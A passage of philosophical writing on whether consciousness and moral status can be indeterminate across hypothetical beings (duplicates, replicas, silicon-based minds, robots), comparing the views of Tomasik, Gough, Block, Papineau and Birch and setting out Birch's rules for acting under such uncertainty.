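Tomasik (2013) thinks that people choose which physical processes to count as suffering, and that it is a mistake to look for suffering the way physicists measure mass. He compares "conscious" to "table", a category that people impose on the world and can apply with complete confidence even though it plays no role in physics. He writes that whether to call a mind conscious is "fundamentally an issue for our hearts to decide".

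Some choices can still be better than others. Most people want to treat two beings alike if they differ only in trivial ways, and Tomasik uses this to extend moral concern widely. Suppose someone copies you atom for atom while you are asleep. When you wake, you can't tell whether you are the original or the copy, so he thinks the two deserve equal weight. He says the same about a brain whose neurons surgeons have replaced with chips. In 2016 he added that this test is less precise than he had thought, because it assumes we already know which systems count as versions of you. He excludes a machine that only looks up stored answers, because he cares about how the behaviour is produced.

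Tomasik also argues that moral concern should come in degrees. Someone who lost the ability to speak would still matter. We could imagine removing one capacity after another until what remained was hardly different from a rock, and he sees no step at which all the value would vanish. He therefore spreads the value over many traits. Using numbers he admits are made up, he suggests that a dog might matter at least half as much as a human, a chicken a quarter as much, and an insect a 150th as much.

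In *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, Gough (2024) describes a "moral option" that reverses the usual explanation, so that a being's moral status is part of what makes it conscious. Moral status alone isn't enough for consciousness, since Gough thinks people in comas, and perhaps rainforests, have moral status without being conscious. A conscious being must also be a fitting object of empathy, which probably requires a point of view.

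Gough's main evidence is the dispute over fish. Both sides agree that fish have a state that makes them avoid damage, competes with their other motives and responds to painkillers, but they disagree about whether it is pain. Some researchers say their tests reflect pain's function of preventing damage. But one of those tests is whether a fish will give up something it wants to get a painkiller, and a painkiller does nothing to prevent damage. Gough thinks this test makes sense only if the researchers are looking for a state that is bad to be in, and concludes that they are already using moral considerations to choose their criteria.

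But researchers would choose the same test if they were only looking for an unpleasant feeling. A creature that feels pain has a reason to give something up for relief, whether or not morality has any part in making it conscious. Gough also needs an account of moral status that doesn't rest on experience, but many of the best-known accounts rest on it.

### Whether suffering can depend on a decision

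Realists about experience object that whether a being suffers can't depend on anyone's choice. A committee could decide that "pain" applies only to beings with human chemistry, but if the being in case D was in agony before that decision, it would still be in agony afterwards.

Block develops this objection by comparing consciousness with heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the usual one. Chemists could decide whether heavy water is a kind of water, and that would settle the question. But if we decided that "consciousness" covers only the human kind, we could still ask whether what Data has feels the same. Block allows that there may be borderline cases, perhaps including fish. He argues that our inability to find an answer doesn't show that there isn't one.

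Tomasik would reply that the committee changes only how people classify what happens inside the being, not what happens there. A realist would say this leaves out how the being feels, which is all that matters. The committee objection is less effective against the version of the moral option Gough offers, in which each being's consciousness depends only on non-moral facts about it, because a committee could be wrong about those facts. Morality helps determine which facts are relevant, as the way people make tea helps determine which shapes count as teapots.

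The realist's conviction is very strong, but it comes from human pain, where the organisation and the physical make-up always occur together. So it is hard to say how far to trust the conviction when only one of them is present.

### The five cases

These disputes make little difference for replicas with human brains. A biochemical replica has human neurons organised in the human way, so it has both P and S. An exact duplicate has both too, but one that formed by chance, like Swampman, lacks a human brain's history. Papineau points out that research on people also can't show whether pain depends on a brain's present state alone or on that state together with its history, because everyone has both. If the concept of pain is vague in this respect too, there may be no fact about whether Swampman's burn hurts.

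A body without a brain has neither the mechanism nor the organisation, so it is not a borderline case. Brain tissue could become a borderline case of the mild kind as it matures.

Case D is almost exactly Papineau's silicon duplicate. Human organisation can be described at many levels, from the chemistry of cells up to the computations of the whole brain. The being in case D matches us at every level above the chemistry, while the robot in case E might match only our behaviour. Most ways of making "conscious" precise would therefore include D, fewer would include E, and hardly any would include E if the robot worked by looking up stored answers.

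| Case | Block | McLaughlin | Papineau and Birch | Tomasik | Gough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Exact duplicate | conscious | conscious | conscious, unless history matters | same concern as for the original | conscious |
| B. Biochemical replica | conscious | conscious | conscious | same concern as for a person | conscious |
| C. Body with no brain | not conscious | not conscious | not conscious | little or none | not conscious, but may have moral status |
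| D. Different chemistry | unknown | not conscious, if the chemistry matters | no fact | about the same as for a person | conscious, if it merits empathy |
| E. Robot | unknown | not conscious | no fact, or not conscious, depending on the program | depends on the program | conscious, if it merits empathy |

### Acting when there is no answer

Suppose surgeons have to operate on the being in case D, and a safe anaesthetic is available. If there is a fact about whether it can feel but they don't know it, they can estimate a probability, weigh the harm of being wrong, and pay for research that might improve the estimate. If there is no fact, research can't reveal one, and a 30 per cent probability that the being feels pain isn't an estimate of anything. The surgeons still have to decide whether to use the anaesthetic, and Birch considers four rules for such cases.

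The first, which he adapts from Robert Williams, allows people to treat the being either way, as long as they are consistent. One arbitrary choice can therefore determine how they must treat other beings. A surgeon who decided that a bird's organisation was enough would have to give the same answer for octopuses and possibly for robots.

The other three rules require people to treat the being as conscious whenever they might cause it suffering, so the surgeons would have to use the anaesthetic. These rules differ over what to do when its interests conflict with those of a being that is definitely conscious. Suppose a laboratory fire threatened a person and several beings like the one in case D. One rule gives them all equal weight, which ignores that only the person would definitely suffer. Another gives the person absolute priority, so rescuers would have to spare her a mild burn even if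 this left the others in what might be agony. The last gives her extra weight, though nobody has a principled way to choose how much. If she counted three times as much as each of the others, rescuers would save her rather than two of them, but not rather than four.

Birch also objects more generally to giving the person any priority. He imagines birds that evolve the ability to reflect on their experiences and on ethics. Their concept of consciousness would be indeterminate between F and the bird mechanism that carries it out, so they could use the same rule to put the interests of birds before ours. The being in case D, whose mind is organised like a human's, could do this too. If it formed its concept of pain from its own burns, it could leave us in the fire on the grounds that only beings with its chemistry definitely feel pain.
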